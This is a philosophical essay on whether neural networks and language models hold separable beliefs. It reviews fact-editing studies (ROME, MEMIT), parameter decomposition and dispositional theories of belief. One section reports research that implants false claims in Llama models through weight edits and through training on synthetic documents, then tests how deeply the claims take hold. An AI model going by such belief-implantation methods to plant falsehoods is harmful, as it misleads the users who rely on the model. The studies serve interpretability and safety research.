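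Adding and deleting a representation is direct evidence that beliefs can change separately, and less direct evidence that one can be active while others are not. In a linear memory, if deleting an opinion doesn't change an answer, the opinion contributed nothing to that answer. In other systems, something else might have made up for the deletion, so an analyst would also have to look at what happened inside the network.

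Ramsey replied in the same year. He raised several difficulties with the network, chiefly that none of its features is both truly distributed and causally discrete. He was now more inclined to side with Forster and Saidel against the 1990 paper's claim that networks sharing a belief need not form a natural kind, and he offered a revised account of what the paper should have said.

Even if his main criticism is right about Forster and Saidel's network, it might not show that distributed storage rules out discreteness in general. The memory with separate cues tests that general claim, but whether it is a counterexample depends on what "truly distributed" means.

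Many writers call a representation distributed if it is extended, meaning that it uses many units or weights instead of one. The philosopher Tim van Gelder thought this definition too weak, according to LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations*, because a mental image spread over an area of the brain would qualify. His stronger requirement is superposition, in which the same resources represent different items. His example is "multiple different associations encoded in one set of weights". In his dissertation, *Distributed Representation* (1989), he describes this as a single point in the space of possible representations that represents many contents at once.

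The linear memory is truly distributed by this definition, because each opinion uses all four weights and a single set of values, (0.75, 0.75, 0.25, 0.25), represents both. It is more fully superposed than Network A, in which only 17 of the 73 weights take part in every judgment. Yet one can delete either opinion without affecting the other.

Van Gelder also held that superposition comes in degrees and depends on how one defines and measures the resources. Ramsey could therefore argue that the memory isn't truly distributed. In the coordinates along k₁ and k₂, the weights are (1, 0.5, 0, 0), so each opinion has its own number, and he could count those numbers as the resources.

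But under this defense, a memory stops being truly distributed as soon as some choice of coordinates separates its contents, so "truly distributed" just means "inseparable". It would then be trivially true that truly distributed beliefs can't be separated. To show that a network's beliefs are truly distributed, Ramsey would need more than the fact that each weight helps to store many items. He would have to show that no choice of coordinates separates those items, which is the question about hidden codes again.

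Smolensky's work on symbolic structures also suggests that how widely beliefs are distributed is independent of whether they can be separated. His *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* describes a general method for storing which value goes with which variable, such as "closed" with "hotel". The codes for both can be spread out to any degree, and storage in local units is a special case. Similarly, in the linear memory, the cues (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0) would give each opinion its own weight. Rotating the cues to k₁ and k₂ spreads the opinions over every weight but leaves all the answers the same.

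Sharing is common even in models that suit folk psychology. According to LibreTexts, many semantic networks represent concepts as sets of features and reuse features across concepts, so a node for paws might help represent both cats and dogs. If sharing resources were enough to prevent separate action, these networks would also fail the test, but Ramsey and colleagues use them as examples of models that pass.

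*Distributed vs. local representation*, also by van Gelder, lists a stricter sense of "distributed", equipotentiality, in which, roughly, each part of the resources can do what the whole does. The linear memory isn't distributed in this sense. If it loses its last two weights, it outputs 0.75 for both questions and no longer distinguishes the hotel from the train. So adjusting every weight can delete an opinion precisely, but cutting out some of the weights can't.

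Research on damaged networks supports a version of Ramsey's point about parts. In a double dissociation, one patient does badly at one task but not another, and a second patient with a different injury shows the reverse. In the 1990s, Martha Farah argued that locally damaged networks can show these specific deficits even if their storage isn't local, so such deficits in patients don't prove that the brain is modular. David Medler, Michael Dawson and Alan Kingstone questioned her assumption that the networks' storage was distributed throughout. They trained a network with 16 hidden units on a logic problem, worked out what each unit did, and removed one unit at a time. Removing units with more local functions caused more severe and specific deficits.

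This is evidence that training can produce partly local structure that nobody designed, so a discrete code is more than a theoretical possibility. It also suggests that if removing a unit removes an ability, the ability was partly local, as Ramsey would expect. But Henry could forget where the car keys are without losing a part of his brain. His brain could instead adjust many connections slightly, as the linear memory does.

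### What nonlinear units change

Most networks have hidden units that squash their totals or cut them off at 0, so the networks' answers are not sums of separate contributions. Suppose the beliefs about the hotel and the train each add 1 to a unit's total, and the unit has a bias of −1.5 and turns negative totals into 0. The unit produces 0.5 with both beliefs and 0 with either one alone, so there is no point in asking how much of the 0.5 comes from each. This is compatible with folk psychology, because people also sometimes need two pieces of evidence before they are convinced. Clouseau would be right to mention both beliefs if someone asked why he distrusts the butler.

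A cut-off can also make beliefs more separate. In the memory with overlapping cues, an opinion about the train adds 0.25 to the total when someone asks about the hotel. If the output unit has a bias of −0.3 and turns negative totals into 0, an interference of 0.25 has no effect by itself, while a total of 1 still produces 0.7. Similarly, a hidden unit whose activation is 0 passes nothing on, however large its outgoing weights are, so anything stored only in those weights is idle for the moment. A sigmoid unit's activation can come close to 0 but never reaches it, so information stored in its outgoing weights can at best be nearly idle.

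The interference formula still has an approximate counterpart. For each weight in a network, one can ask how quickly the answer to an input x changes as the weight changes. Call the list of these rates g(x). If someone adjusts the weights by a small amount s·g(xⱼ) in order to change the answer to xⱼ, then:

change in the answer to xᵢ ≈ s × (g(xᵢ) · g(xⱼ))

In the linear memory, g(x) is just x, so the overlap is again the overlap of the cues. In a network with hidden units, g(x) also depends on the weights and on which units are active, so two statements with similar codes might have little overlap, or two with different codes might have a lot. We therefore can't tell from Network A's input codes alone how separately its beliefs could change. The formula holds only for small adjustments. Larger ones can have side effects that it doesn't predict, a problem researchers also face when they edit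 facts in language models.

A researcher can also look for a hidden code in a nonlinear network by recording what its hidden units do. In the method that *What the #$*%! is a Subsymbol?* describes, the researcher freezes the weights after training, presents every training pattern again and records each hidden unit's activation for each one. The method is designed for value units, which respond strongly only when their total input is close to a particular value. A search for hidden structure therefore need not rely on inspecting the weights, which was all that a critic of Network A could do with the published diagrams.

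### What feedback changes

None of the memories described so far meets the requirement for a variable role, and neither does Network A. A memory with recurrent connections can meet it. A small example, again only an illustration, combines recurrent connections with fully superposed storage.

It is a Hopfield network, a type of memory that the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982, in which every unit connects to every other. It has four units, each with a value of 1, −1 or, before it has settled, 0. Clouseau's belief about the hotel is the pattern (1, 1, 1, 1), and his belief about the train is (1, 1, −1, −1). Storing a pattern adds the product of each pair of units' values to the weight between them, so each belief contributes to all six weights. After both beliefs are stored, the weight between units 1 and 2 and the weight between units 3 and 4 are both 2, and the other four weights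 are 0.

A question about the butler holds units 1 and 2 at 1. If Clouseau has just walked past the shuttered hotel, a trace of this sets unit 3 to 1. Unit 4 then receives a total of 2 from unit 3, switches to 1, and completes the hotel pattern. If he has just heard a complaint about the trains, unit 3 starts at −1, unit 4 also becomes −1, and the network completes the train pattern. Further units can signal the conclusion that the butler is lying when units 3 and 4 are both at 1 or both at −1. With the same question and the same weights, Clouseau therefore reaches the same conclusion through the hotel belief on one occasion and the train belief on the other. So recurrence does allow a variable role, even if every weight helps to store both beliefs.

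The network also reproduces the kind of case that Clark's test gets wrong, in which a second belief would have led to the same conclusion. Deleting the hotel pattern reduces each of the six weights by 1. If Clouseau then walks past the hotel and considers the butler, unit 3 receives −2 and unit 4 receives −1, so both switch to −1, the network completes the train pattern, and he still concludes that the butler is lying. Clark's test would wrongly imply that the hotel belief played no part before the deletion. But anyone who recorded the units' activity before the deletion would have seen the hotel pattern appear and could tell which belief was responsible.

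A larger network of this type would keep its memories less separate. According to LibreTexts, a Hopfield network with N units can hold only about 0.18N distinct memories, or roughly 180 for 1,000 units. The small example exceeds this proportion because its two patterns are at right angles.

Ramsey could reply that only the activation pattern is discrete here, and that the stored beliefs are still entangled. This is partly right, because the stored train belief has some effect while the network is completing the hotel pattern. It pushes unit 4 towards −1 with a strength of 1, but the stored hotel belief pushes the unit towards 1 with a strength of 3. Still, the pattern the network settles on depends on what it has stored, so the stored hotel belief has its effect by producing the hotel pattern. When people say that Clouseau's belief about the train played no role in his inference, they mean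 that he didn't reason from it. They probably aren't denying that it had some effect while he was recalling his belief about the hotel.

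## What experiments on language models show about stored facts

Clouseau's opinions stayed separate in the memories that held them because someone chose the cues by hand. In a language model, training determines both the weights and the cues, so finding out how separate the stored facts are requires experiments.

### Editing one fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, changed single facts in a language model by altering its weights directly. They first looked for the place where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, recalls a fact such as the location of the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle. Their method, causal tracing, takes three runs:

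1. The model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" as usual, and the researchers record its activations.
2. They add random noise to the numbers that encode "Space Needle", so that the model will probably get the answer wrong.
3. They repeat the noisy run but restore some of the recorded activations at one point, and measure how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the layer 15 activations at the end of the subject's name brought back 8.7 of those points. Much of this effect came from the feed-forward layers, small two-layer networks that process each word's activations between rounds of attention.

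Meng and colleagues then treated the second weight matrix of one feed-forward layer, W, as a linear memory like Clouseau's, except that each cue (they call it a key) retrieves a list of numbers instead of just one. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they need a key k* and a value v*. The key is the average activation that the name "Space Needle" produces inside the layer across 50 short contexts. The value is an output that would make the model answer "Paris" while hardly changing how it completes "Space Needle is a". The edit then replaces W with:

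Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

C summarises the keys that the layer receives from ordinary text, and Λ is a list of numbers scaled so that the new matrix returns exactly v* for k*. The added term is a column multiplied by a row, which makes it a rank-one matrix, hence the method's name, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). The effect on any other key k follows from the formula:

change in output for k = (v* − Wk*) × [(C⁻¹k*) · k] / [(C⁻¹k*) · k*]

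The fraction is 1 for k* itself and should be small for other keys. If k* is (1, 1) and another fact has the key (1, 0), the fraction without C is 0.5, so the other fact receives half of the change. If ordinary text uses the first entry much more than the second, so that C weights them 9 to 1, the fraction falls to 0.1. The edit acts mostly along directions that other facts seldom use, much as the corrected deletion did for Clouseau's overlapping cues.

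Meng and colleagues tested the method on false facts. The first two columns below give the percentage of cases in which the model assigned a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one. The last column gives the percentage of cases in which the model still assigned a higher probability to the old answer when asked about similar subjects for which that answer is true.

| Model | Edited statement | Reworded statement | Similar subjects |
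| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, ordinary retraining of one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| GPT-J, ordinary retraining of one layer | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

After GPT-2 XL was edited to give Pierre Curie's field as medicine, it wrote that Curie was known for inventing the first vaccine. It still placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in astronomy.

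Stich pointed out in 1988 that retraining a network to reverse one answer alters weights throughout it. The matrix that ROME edits in GPT-2 XL has about ten million weights, and the edit can change nearly all of them. These results suggest that such widespread changes can still have a narrow effect.

The edit may change something smaller than a belief, however. Meng and colleagues found that the edits work in only one direction. Editing the model to place the Space Needle in Paris does not change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is". Changing that completion takes a second edit. A person who came to believe that the Space Needle was in Paris would be unlikely to keep naming it as Seattle's landmark.

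### Side effects and missing consequences

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested what else changes when one fact in a model is edited. In one of their examples, the edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe. The model should still give the same answer about Prince's mother and still name Tyka Nelson as his sister. But it should now name Prince as Carminowe's sibling, and include Carminowe among the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince.

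They counted only edits that had worked and only questions that the model could answer beforehand. For GPT-2 XL, the percentages of correct answers on four of their six tests were:

| Test | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Other facts about the subject stay the same | 34.4 | 37.6 | 39.1 |
| Logical consequences follow | 39.1 | 26.5 | 29.0 |
| The new fact combines with facts about its object | 17.0 | 37.9 | 35.3 |
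| The new fact combines with facts about another subject | 13.6 | 37.7 | 39.1 |

MEND uses a second network to work out the change in weights, and MEMIT extends ROME to many facts at once.

The first row is the strongest evidence against separate change. After a ROME edit, the model gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the other questions about the same subject, all of which it had answered correctly before. This seems to conflict with the good results for similar subjects. The results differ partly because Cohen and colleagues' test is harder, since the model has to produce the right name, not merely prefer it to one alternative. ROME's formula suggests another reason, which is that the key k* stands for the subject rather than the proposition, so the full change can affect anything else the layer retrieves with the key for "Prince".

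If so, repeated edits to one subject should be especially difficult. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) proposes a method for such edits. The method's overall score on Llama 3.1 8B was 67.3% after 20 successive edits and 59.2% after 40.

An edited model can lose facts unrelated to the edit and still keep others that contradict it. Keeping the contradictory facts is a different kind of failure, because some beliefs ought to change together, as Egan's example of the unplugged phone showed.

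The model's reasoning ability is probably not the main obstacle. When Cohen and colleagues left the weights unchanged and began the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact, LLaMA 7B scored 29 points higher on average than it did with ROME. It could draw many of the consequences of a fact in its context, but not of the same sort of fact after an edit had put it in the weights. They also examined 200 of LLaMA's failures after ROME edits. The model gave its old answer in only about a fifth of them, said something like "unknown" in 45%, and gave a wrong or irrelevant answer in the rest.

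### Whether an edit replaces the old fact

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether a successful edit changes a fact where the model stores it. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers, could recall. For each fact, they used causal tracing to measure how much each layer contributed to recalling it, then measured how well a ROME edit in that layer worked.

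Tracing results barely predicted how well edits worked, although edits should have done best in the layers where tracing found a fact if they worked by replacing it. At layer 6, where researchers usually edit this model, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. ROME was highly successful in every layer tested except the last, even though tracing placed many facts well outside the usual range for editing. When Hase and colleagues designed a version of the editing task to resemble causal tracing as closely as possible, tracing results and edit success were related, but the choice of layer still mattered far more.

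An edit can succeed at a layer that doesn't store the fact, because each layer adds its output to a running total. Suppose layer 18 adds 2 to the score for "Seattle". An edit at layer 6 that eventually adds 5 to the score for "Paris" will change the answer, but layer 18 still adds its 2. On the storage reading, one could say the model still has the old belief and the edit masks it, as packing masks the fragility of a glass. A dispositionalist would look at how the model now treats the Space Needle across many tasks, and Cohen and colleagues' results suggest that its behavior would often be inconsistent. A successful edit doesn't prove on either view that the original fact had its own location in the model.

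Later work has found no general rule about where models store facts. According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), most GPT models recall facts mainly through their early feed-forward layers, while most Qwen models rely heavily on early attention layers. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) repeats the comparison between tracing and editing on models that fill in blanked-out words instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, the layers that tracing identified were also the best to edit (a correlation of 0.98). In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits also worked in layers where tracing found little.

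### Thousands of edits in a row

Repeatedly editing the facts stored in a language model has often damaged its general abilities, whereas people revise their beliefs constantly without losing the ability to speak. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trace this damage to a small number of dominant directions in each weight matrix, on which the model's general abilities depend. Each edit disturbs these directions a little, and after enough edits the model breaks down. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues keep edits out of those directions, a method they tested on sequences of up to 20,000 edits.

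*More Edits, More Stable* (2026) examines methods that also still work after 20,000 edits, and attributes their success to a step that normalises each update. This step limits the size of the updates and makes them nearly perpendicular, so they interfere less. Without it, performance collapses immediately. This is consistent with the linear memory, where overlap caused the interference. *HiEdit* (2026) instead learns which layers to edit for each fact. In its examples from Llama-3-8B, rival methods often produced garbled text or lost earlier edits after thousands of changes, while HiEdit kept both early and recent ones.

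So a language model can hold thousands of new facts added one at a time, and most of them need not disturb the rest. This shows that the weights can store facts separately. It is much weaker evidence that ordinary training stored the original facts that way, because the editing methods themselves keep the new facts separate.

Similar evidence suggests that a whole body of facts can be separate from the skill of using language. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) describes small models with a feed-forward layer built to store which author wrote which book. Replacing this layer with one that stored different authors made the models only about 3% worse at predicting the other words in a sentence. However, these models were designed with a separate layer for facts, and the swap changed the whole set at once.

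### Facts implanted by training

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked how deeply a model believes a claim that researchers have implanted in it. They implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Some were plausible reports of recent events, while others, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, contradicted basic science.

The researchers compared three methods. The first was a persuasive prompt, and the second was AlphaEdit, a more recent method of editing weights. For the third, another model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, from an imaginary world in which the claim was true. The researchers then trained Llama on these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

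A model counted as believing a claim deeply if it used the claim in related tasks, kept to it when challenged, and represented it internally the way it represents true claims. For the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the tasks included writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The researchers challenged the model by telling it that its training had included something false, or by having a second model argue with it over four turns.

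Prompted models used the claims in their work but often gave them up when challenged. AlphaEdit did poorly on nearly everything. Models trained on documents usually both used and defended the claims, but not when the claims were blatantly false. Giving Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, more time to think made almost no difference to the claims it had learned this way.

For the internal test, Slocum and colleagues trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using the model's activations. The probes classified most of the document-trained claims as true. A stricter probe, designed to distinguish implanted falsehoods from truths, could do so for all but the most plausible claims. Slocum and colleagues caution that this does not prove disbelief, since the probe might have detected the unusual style of the artificial documents.

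These results fit dispositionalism better than the idea that a belief is a single entry someone can rewrite. The edits that came closest to producing belief taught a whole background along with the claim. The model taught a false law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text that stated it. Schwitzgebel would probably say that this model, like Juliet, is in between believing and not believing.

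The results are less informative about separate change, because the three measures concern how firmly a claim takes hold, not what else changes. However, models trained without the ordinary web pages and a special tag at the start of each artificial document tended to bring up the implanted claim when answering unrelated questions. A person who has just learned something exciting may do that too, but a belief about baking should usually stay inactive when the question is about tax.

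*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) also teaches facts through background stories and questions that take several steps to answer. When Qwen3 learned facts in five batches, its performance on earlier batches declined only modestly, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, did not fall.

### Which weights an answer needs

Testing for selective activity requires a way to tell which stored information a network uses to produce an answer. Parameter decomposition methods try to provide one by splitting the network's weights into components, so that each input needs only a few of them. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduce the idea in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* with the example of a network that knows the sky is blue. They contend that a single direction in the space of all the weights implements this knowledge,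 even though it may involve many neurons in many layers. Changing the weights along this direction changes the output when the network uses the fact, but when it doesn't, one can remove that part of the weights without any effect.

If facts were stored like this, Ramsey and colleagues would have the hidden code they asked their critics to find. But the sky example was only a supposition. Braun and colleagues' method splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. The components should be as simple as possible, and reproducing any given output should take as few of them as possible. Braun and colleagues tested the method on three toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew, and it recovered those mechanisms with small errors.

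The method was too expensive for larger networks, because every component was as big as the network itself. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, used much smaller pieces. They divided each weight matrix into rank-one components, like the term that ROME adds:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ

Each component responds to one pattern in the incoming activations, v, and adds another, u, to the output. A second network estimates how important each component is for a given input, on a scale from 0 to 1. During training, the method multiplies each component by a random number m:

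m = g + (1 − g)r

Here g is the component's estimated importance and r is a random number between 0 and 1. A component with g = 1 stays as it is, and one with g = 0 may shrink by any amount or vanish. The output has to stay nearly the same whatever the random numbers are, while a penalty pushes every g towards 0. A component therefore counts as idle only if the network can do without all or part of it, even when other idle components are also shrunk or removed.

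This gives a reasonable answer to the puzzle about contributions that cancel, such as those Clouseau's opinion about the train made to the hotel answer. If that opinion is a single component, multiplying it by any number leaves the hotel answer unchanged, so the opinion is idle. If two different components cancel each other, both count as active, because removing either one alone would change the output.

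This method, too, was at first used only on toy networks. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) were the first to use it to decompose a whole language model, which had four layers and 67 million weights. They replaced some of the random removals with removals chosen to do as much damage as possible. Of the 38,912 components available, about 10,000 were really used. The model needed an average of 205 of these, or about 2%, at each position in a text.

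This is the best evidence so far that most of what a trained language model has stored can be inactive at any moment. Network A stored its facts in shared weights, which made it seem that no stored fact could be inactive. A language model's weights may be in use just as constantly, but most of its components, which are spread across shared weights, are inactive at any moment.

The separation between important and idle components is imperfect. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the components classed as important, the model predicted about as poorly as it had after 12% of its original training. A determined enough search could also find combinations of supposedly idle components whose removal drastically changed the output. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that idle components are often slightly involved, and suggest treating importance as a matter of degree. This is probably compatible with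 folk psychology, since few people would insist that Alice's wish to send e-mail had no effect at all on her when she went to see her assistant.

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied decomposition to larger models. They decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small together, but only one matrix in each of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. Their method ties each component to a feature in the model's activations. To test whether the components were coherent, they showed a judge model five texts, four in which a component was active and one chosen for a different component, and asked it to find the odd one out. For the Qwen matrix, the judge succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 22% for components found by Bushnaq and colleagues' method. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

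For these comparisons on larger models, Cao and colleagues fixed the average number of active components at 32 in advance, so the small number is not a finding. They also dropped the requirement that the network work without any combination of its inactive components. Their method identifies meaningful parts of larger models, but it provides weaker evidence that the other parts are doing nothing.

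### What the components stand for

Most of the components found so far are not candidates for beliefs. Some in Bushnaq and colleagues' model, for example, help to close brackets. After the text "< u , v", the model gave the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing one component reduced this to 0.158, removing another reduced it to 0.243, and removing both reduced it to 0.046. The model then predicted other closing marks. These components make a specific causal contribution to the answer, but that contribution is a skill with punctuation.

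Some components of language models respond to a particular topic. In GPT-2 small, Cao and colleagues found one that is active in text about television networks such as NBC, ABC and Fox. It passes information to a second component, which is active in text about news more generally. One could perhaps read this connection as the belief that NBC is a news organisation, but it might equally be a loose association between topics.

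Chalmers distinguishes finding a system's concepts from finding its propositional attitudes, and warns that the same concepts can be active in very different thoughts. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Likewise, a component for dogs and a component for fur are not enough for a model to believe that dogs have fur, since both would presumably also be active when it reads that dogs have no fur.

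To find a component for the proposition that dogs have fur, researchers would have to show that the model needs it to judge or use that fact, but not to deal with dogs' legs or cats' fur. Such a component may not exist. If a model retrieves many facts about Prince with a single key, as the side effects of editing suggest, those facts may tend to become active together. The model would then selectively activate something like a file on a subject. That would still distinguish beliefs about the hotel from beliefs about the train, as Clouseau's case requires, but not two beliefs about the same hotel from each other.

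### Answers that go through an intermediate step

To play a variable role, stored facts must be able to serve as premises. The best-known evidence that they can comes from a 2025 Anthropic study of how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the phrase "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answers "Austin" without writing any intermediate steps, but the researchers found that features for Texas became active before it answered. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

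If the model had memorised the whole phrase with its answer, changing Texas to California at the intermediate step should not have produced California's capital, so that step does affect the answer. This also fits the earlier suggestion about how a stored belief could contribute to a conclusion without needing weights of its own. The stored link between Dallas and Texas activates the concept of Texas, and the link between Texas and Austin then leads to the answer. However, only the concept of Texas becomes active. The proposition that Dallas is in Texas is at most implicit in how that concept was activated.

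More recent experiments have found similar steps in other models. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) used puzzles that pair a city with the capital of its country, such as Lausanne with Bern, and never name the country. Gemma-2-27B appears to work out the country first, mainly through a small number of attention heads. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) showed a model the Canadian flag and asked which administrative division contains the country's capital. Changing the activations related to the country, but not the flag or the question, changed the answer from "Ottawa, Ontario" to "Athens, Attica". A similar attempt with the code of an airport serving the capital failed.

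*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews evidence that language models often fail a two-step question even when they can answer each step separately. In some of these failures, the model retrieves the intermediate answer correctly, but its later layers don't use it. A stored fact can thus become active without affecting the conclusion, much as a person may remember that the hotel is closed but fail to see that this matters.

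### One answer by different routes

Clouseau's case requires more than an intermediate step, because his route to the same conclusion has to vary. The Dallas study found something close to this, with one path from Dallas to Austin through Texas and another that was more direct. But the model used both paths in the same answer, which makes it more like a Clouseau who relies on two reasons at once.

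*KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that causal tracing placed a model's knowledge that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at different layers depending on the prompt's wording. It was layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for a prompt beginning "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for a third wording. The model may recall the fact by different routes, but the paper concludes more cautiously that tracing is not precise enough to assign a fact to a single layer. Even if the routes do differ, they may all draw on the same belief.

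The bracket example gives clearer evidence that the same answer can rest on partly different components in different contexts. The model also predicts ">" after the shorter text "< u", but with a probability of only 0.119. Bushnaq and colleagues found broadly similar components behind both predictions, but the longer text brought in additional ones, apparently because it looked more like mathematics. It seems likely that the components behind stored facts can also vary with context, but this example involves a skill and does not show that.

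A direct test would give a model two unrelated facts, each of which is a good reason to doubt the butler, and then ask the same question after a reminder of one or the other. Researchers could then disrupt the activations for each fact in turn. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) describes a suitable measure for two-step questions. Instead of restoring part of a damaged run, as Meng and colleagues did, it puts one damaged activation into a normal run:

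effect = probability of the answer in the normal run − probability with the damaged activation

If the model resembles Clouseau, damaging the activation for the hotel should have a large effect after a reminder of the hotel and little effect after a reminder of the train. Like Clark's test, this measure could miss a reason that was at work if the other fact made up for the damage. Researchers would therefore also need to damage both activations and restore one at a time, to see whether either is enough to bring the answer back.

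## Whether a disposition can be a cause

Even if this test showed that a language model's beliefs about the hotel and the train were entirely separate, it would still be unclear whether either belief could cause anything. The dispositional proposal identifies beliefs with dispositions, and some philosophers think that dispositions never cause anything. Molière mocked explanations that rely on dispositions in a play where a character says opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to put people to sleep. "The network produced the pattern for 'Dogs have fur' because it was disposed to" sounds equally empty.

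### Three theses about dispositions

In *Three theses about dispositions* (1982), Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson argued that every disposition has a causal base, that the disposition is distinct from this base, and that the disposition itself causes nothing.

Their definition of a causal base appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dispositions. If a disposition always manifests when triggered, its causal base is the property, or combination of properties, that is causally sufficient for the manifestation once the trigger occurs. When Network A judges that dogs have fur, the trigger is the input and the base is the values of the 41 weights involved.

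"Three Theses about Dispositions" argues that every disposition has a base, using the example of someone knocking a glass in a world where earlier conditions determine everything that happens. If those conditions determine that the glass won't break, it isn't fragile. If they determine that it will, some property of the glass, together with the knock, was sufficient for the breaking, and that property is the base of its fragility. Some philosophers make an exception for electrons, which have no known parts and whose charge may be a disposition without a base. There is no such doubt about neural networks, because their dispositions are based in weights that anyone with access can read.

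Philosophers who hold that a disposition is distinct from its base have two main arguments. The first is that things with different structures can share a disposition. Crystal glasses and eggshells are both fragile, but fragility can't be identical to two different structures. The second argument comes from Saul Kripke's work on names. If "fragility" and the name of a certain molecular structure stood for the same property, they would do so in every possible situation. But a glass could have been fragile because of some other structure, so the two names must stand for different properties.

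Network A has 73 weights, so each possible setting of them is a point in a 73-dimensional space. Under the formal definition, the settings at which the network believes p form a region of that space, B_p.

The network's actual weights are one point in this region, while the belief is the property of being somewhere in the region. They differ as living at a particular address in Lyon differs from living in France. The same point also lies in the regions for "Cats have fur", "Fish have gills" and everything else the network believes.

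If the actual weights and the input are sufficient to produce the pattern, the disposition seems to contribute nothing. This is supposed to show that dispositions do nothing. McKitrick (1999), in *The Metaphysics of Dispositions*, calls this the "no work" argument.

If the "no work" argument succeeds, it affects much more than fragility. Ned Block described a machine that sells Coke for ten cents and takes nickels and dimes. After someone puts in one nickel, the machine is in a state in which a second nickel will get a Coke. This state is a kind of disposition, and metal gears or wooden levers could equally well realise it. According to the argument, only the position of the gears helps to release the Coke. Many philosophers think that mental states resemble the machine's states. If they do, the argument implies that John's belief that there was beer in the refrigerator did not cause him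 to go to the kitchen.

But this doesn't help Ramsey and colleagues, because the argument applies regardless of how the base stores information. A robot with a sentence about water in its memory also has a disposition to answer questions about water. Its belief is a cause if it is the stored sentence, which is the base of that disposition, but not if it is the disposition itself. The "no work" argument is therefore a problem for dispositionalism about belief in general, and is no reason to think that networks are worse off than other systems.

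### Whether the base leaves nothing to do

McKitrick defends dispositions as causes. In reply to Molière's joke, she argues that a connection in meaning doesn't rule out a causal one. It is trivially true that the cause of the fire caused the fire, but the fire still had a cause. Explanations that cite dispositions can also be informative. Jackson himself says that if a glass broke because it was fragile, we learn that the glass's nature was responsible, rather than some peculiarity in the way someone struck it.

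She mainly argues against the assumption that if one set of properties is sufficient for an effect, no other property can be a cause of it. She suggests, as a first approximation, that a property is a cause if it belongs to a set that is sufficient for the effect, given the laws of nature, and that has no smaller sufficient part. An effect can have several such sets. When a glass breaks, its structure and the blow form one, and its fragility and the blow form another. She admits that this definition counts too many properties as causes. If a refrigerator is such that it cools if it hums, this fact and the humming are together sufficient for cooling, but the humming doesn't cause the cooling.

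Jonathan Schaffer also argues that an effect can easily have more than one sufficient cause. When a large round rock breaks a window, either half might have been enough, but nobody concludes that one half did nothing. The comparison is imperfect, because a disposition and its base are not two parts of an object. But this also makes it odd to treat them as competing causes, just as it would be odd to say that living in France competes with living in Lyon when someone does the first by doing the second.

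Stephen Yablo goes further and argues that the more general property can be the better candidate for the cause. In his example, a pigeon trained to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle's being scarlet was sufficient for the peck, but its being red seems a better candidate for the cause, because the pigeon would have pecked at other shades of red too. Likewise, Network A would still have judged that dogs have fur if its weights had been slightly different but still within the region. This seems a good reason to count the belief as a cause, or at least to doubt that the base is the whole cause.

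### One base with two dispositions

David Armstrong avoided the "no work" argument by identifying a disposition with its base. He reasoned that a disposition is by definition whatever plays a certain causal role, and that scientists discover that the base plays it. On this view, a belief has all the effects of its base in the weights. Armstrong accepted that a different property could have played the role, and that the disposition would then have been that property.

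The identification becomes awkward when two dispositions share a base. McKitrick's example is a metal, which conducts both heat and electricity. DoITPoMS, an online teaching resource on materials science, explains that free electrons are mainly responsible for both. As a result, the two conductivities are related by the Wiedemann–Franz law:

thermal conductivity / electrical conductivity = L × temperature

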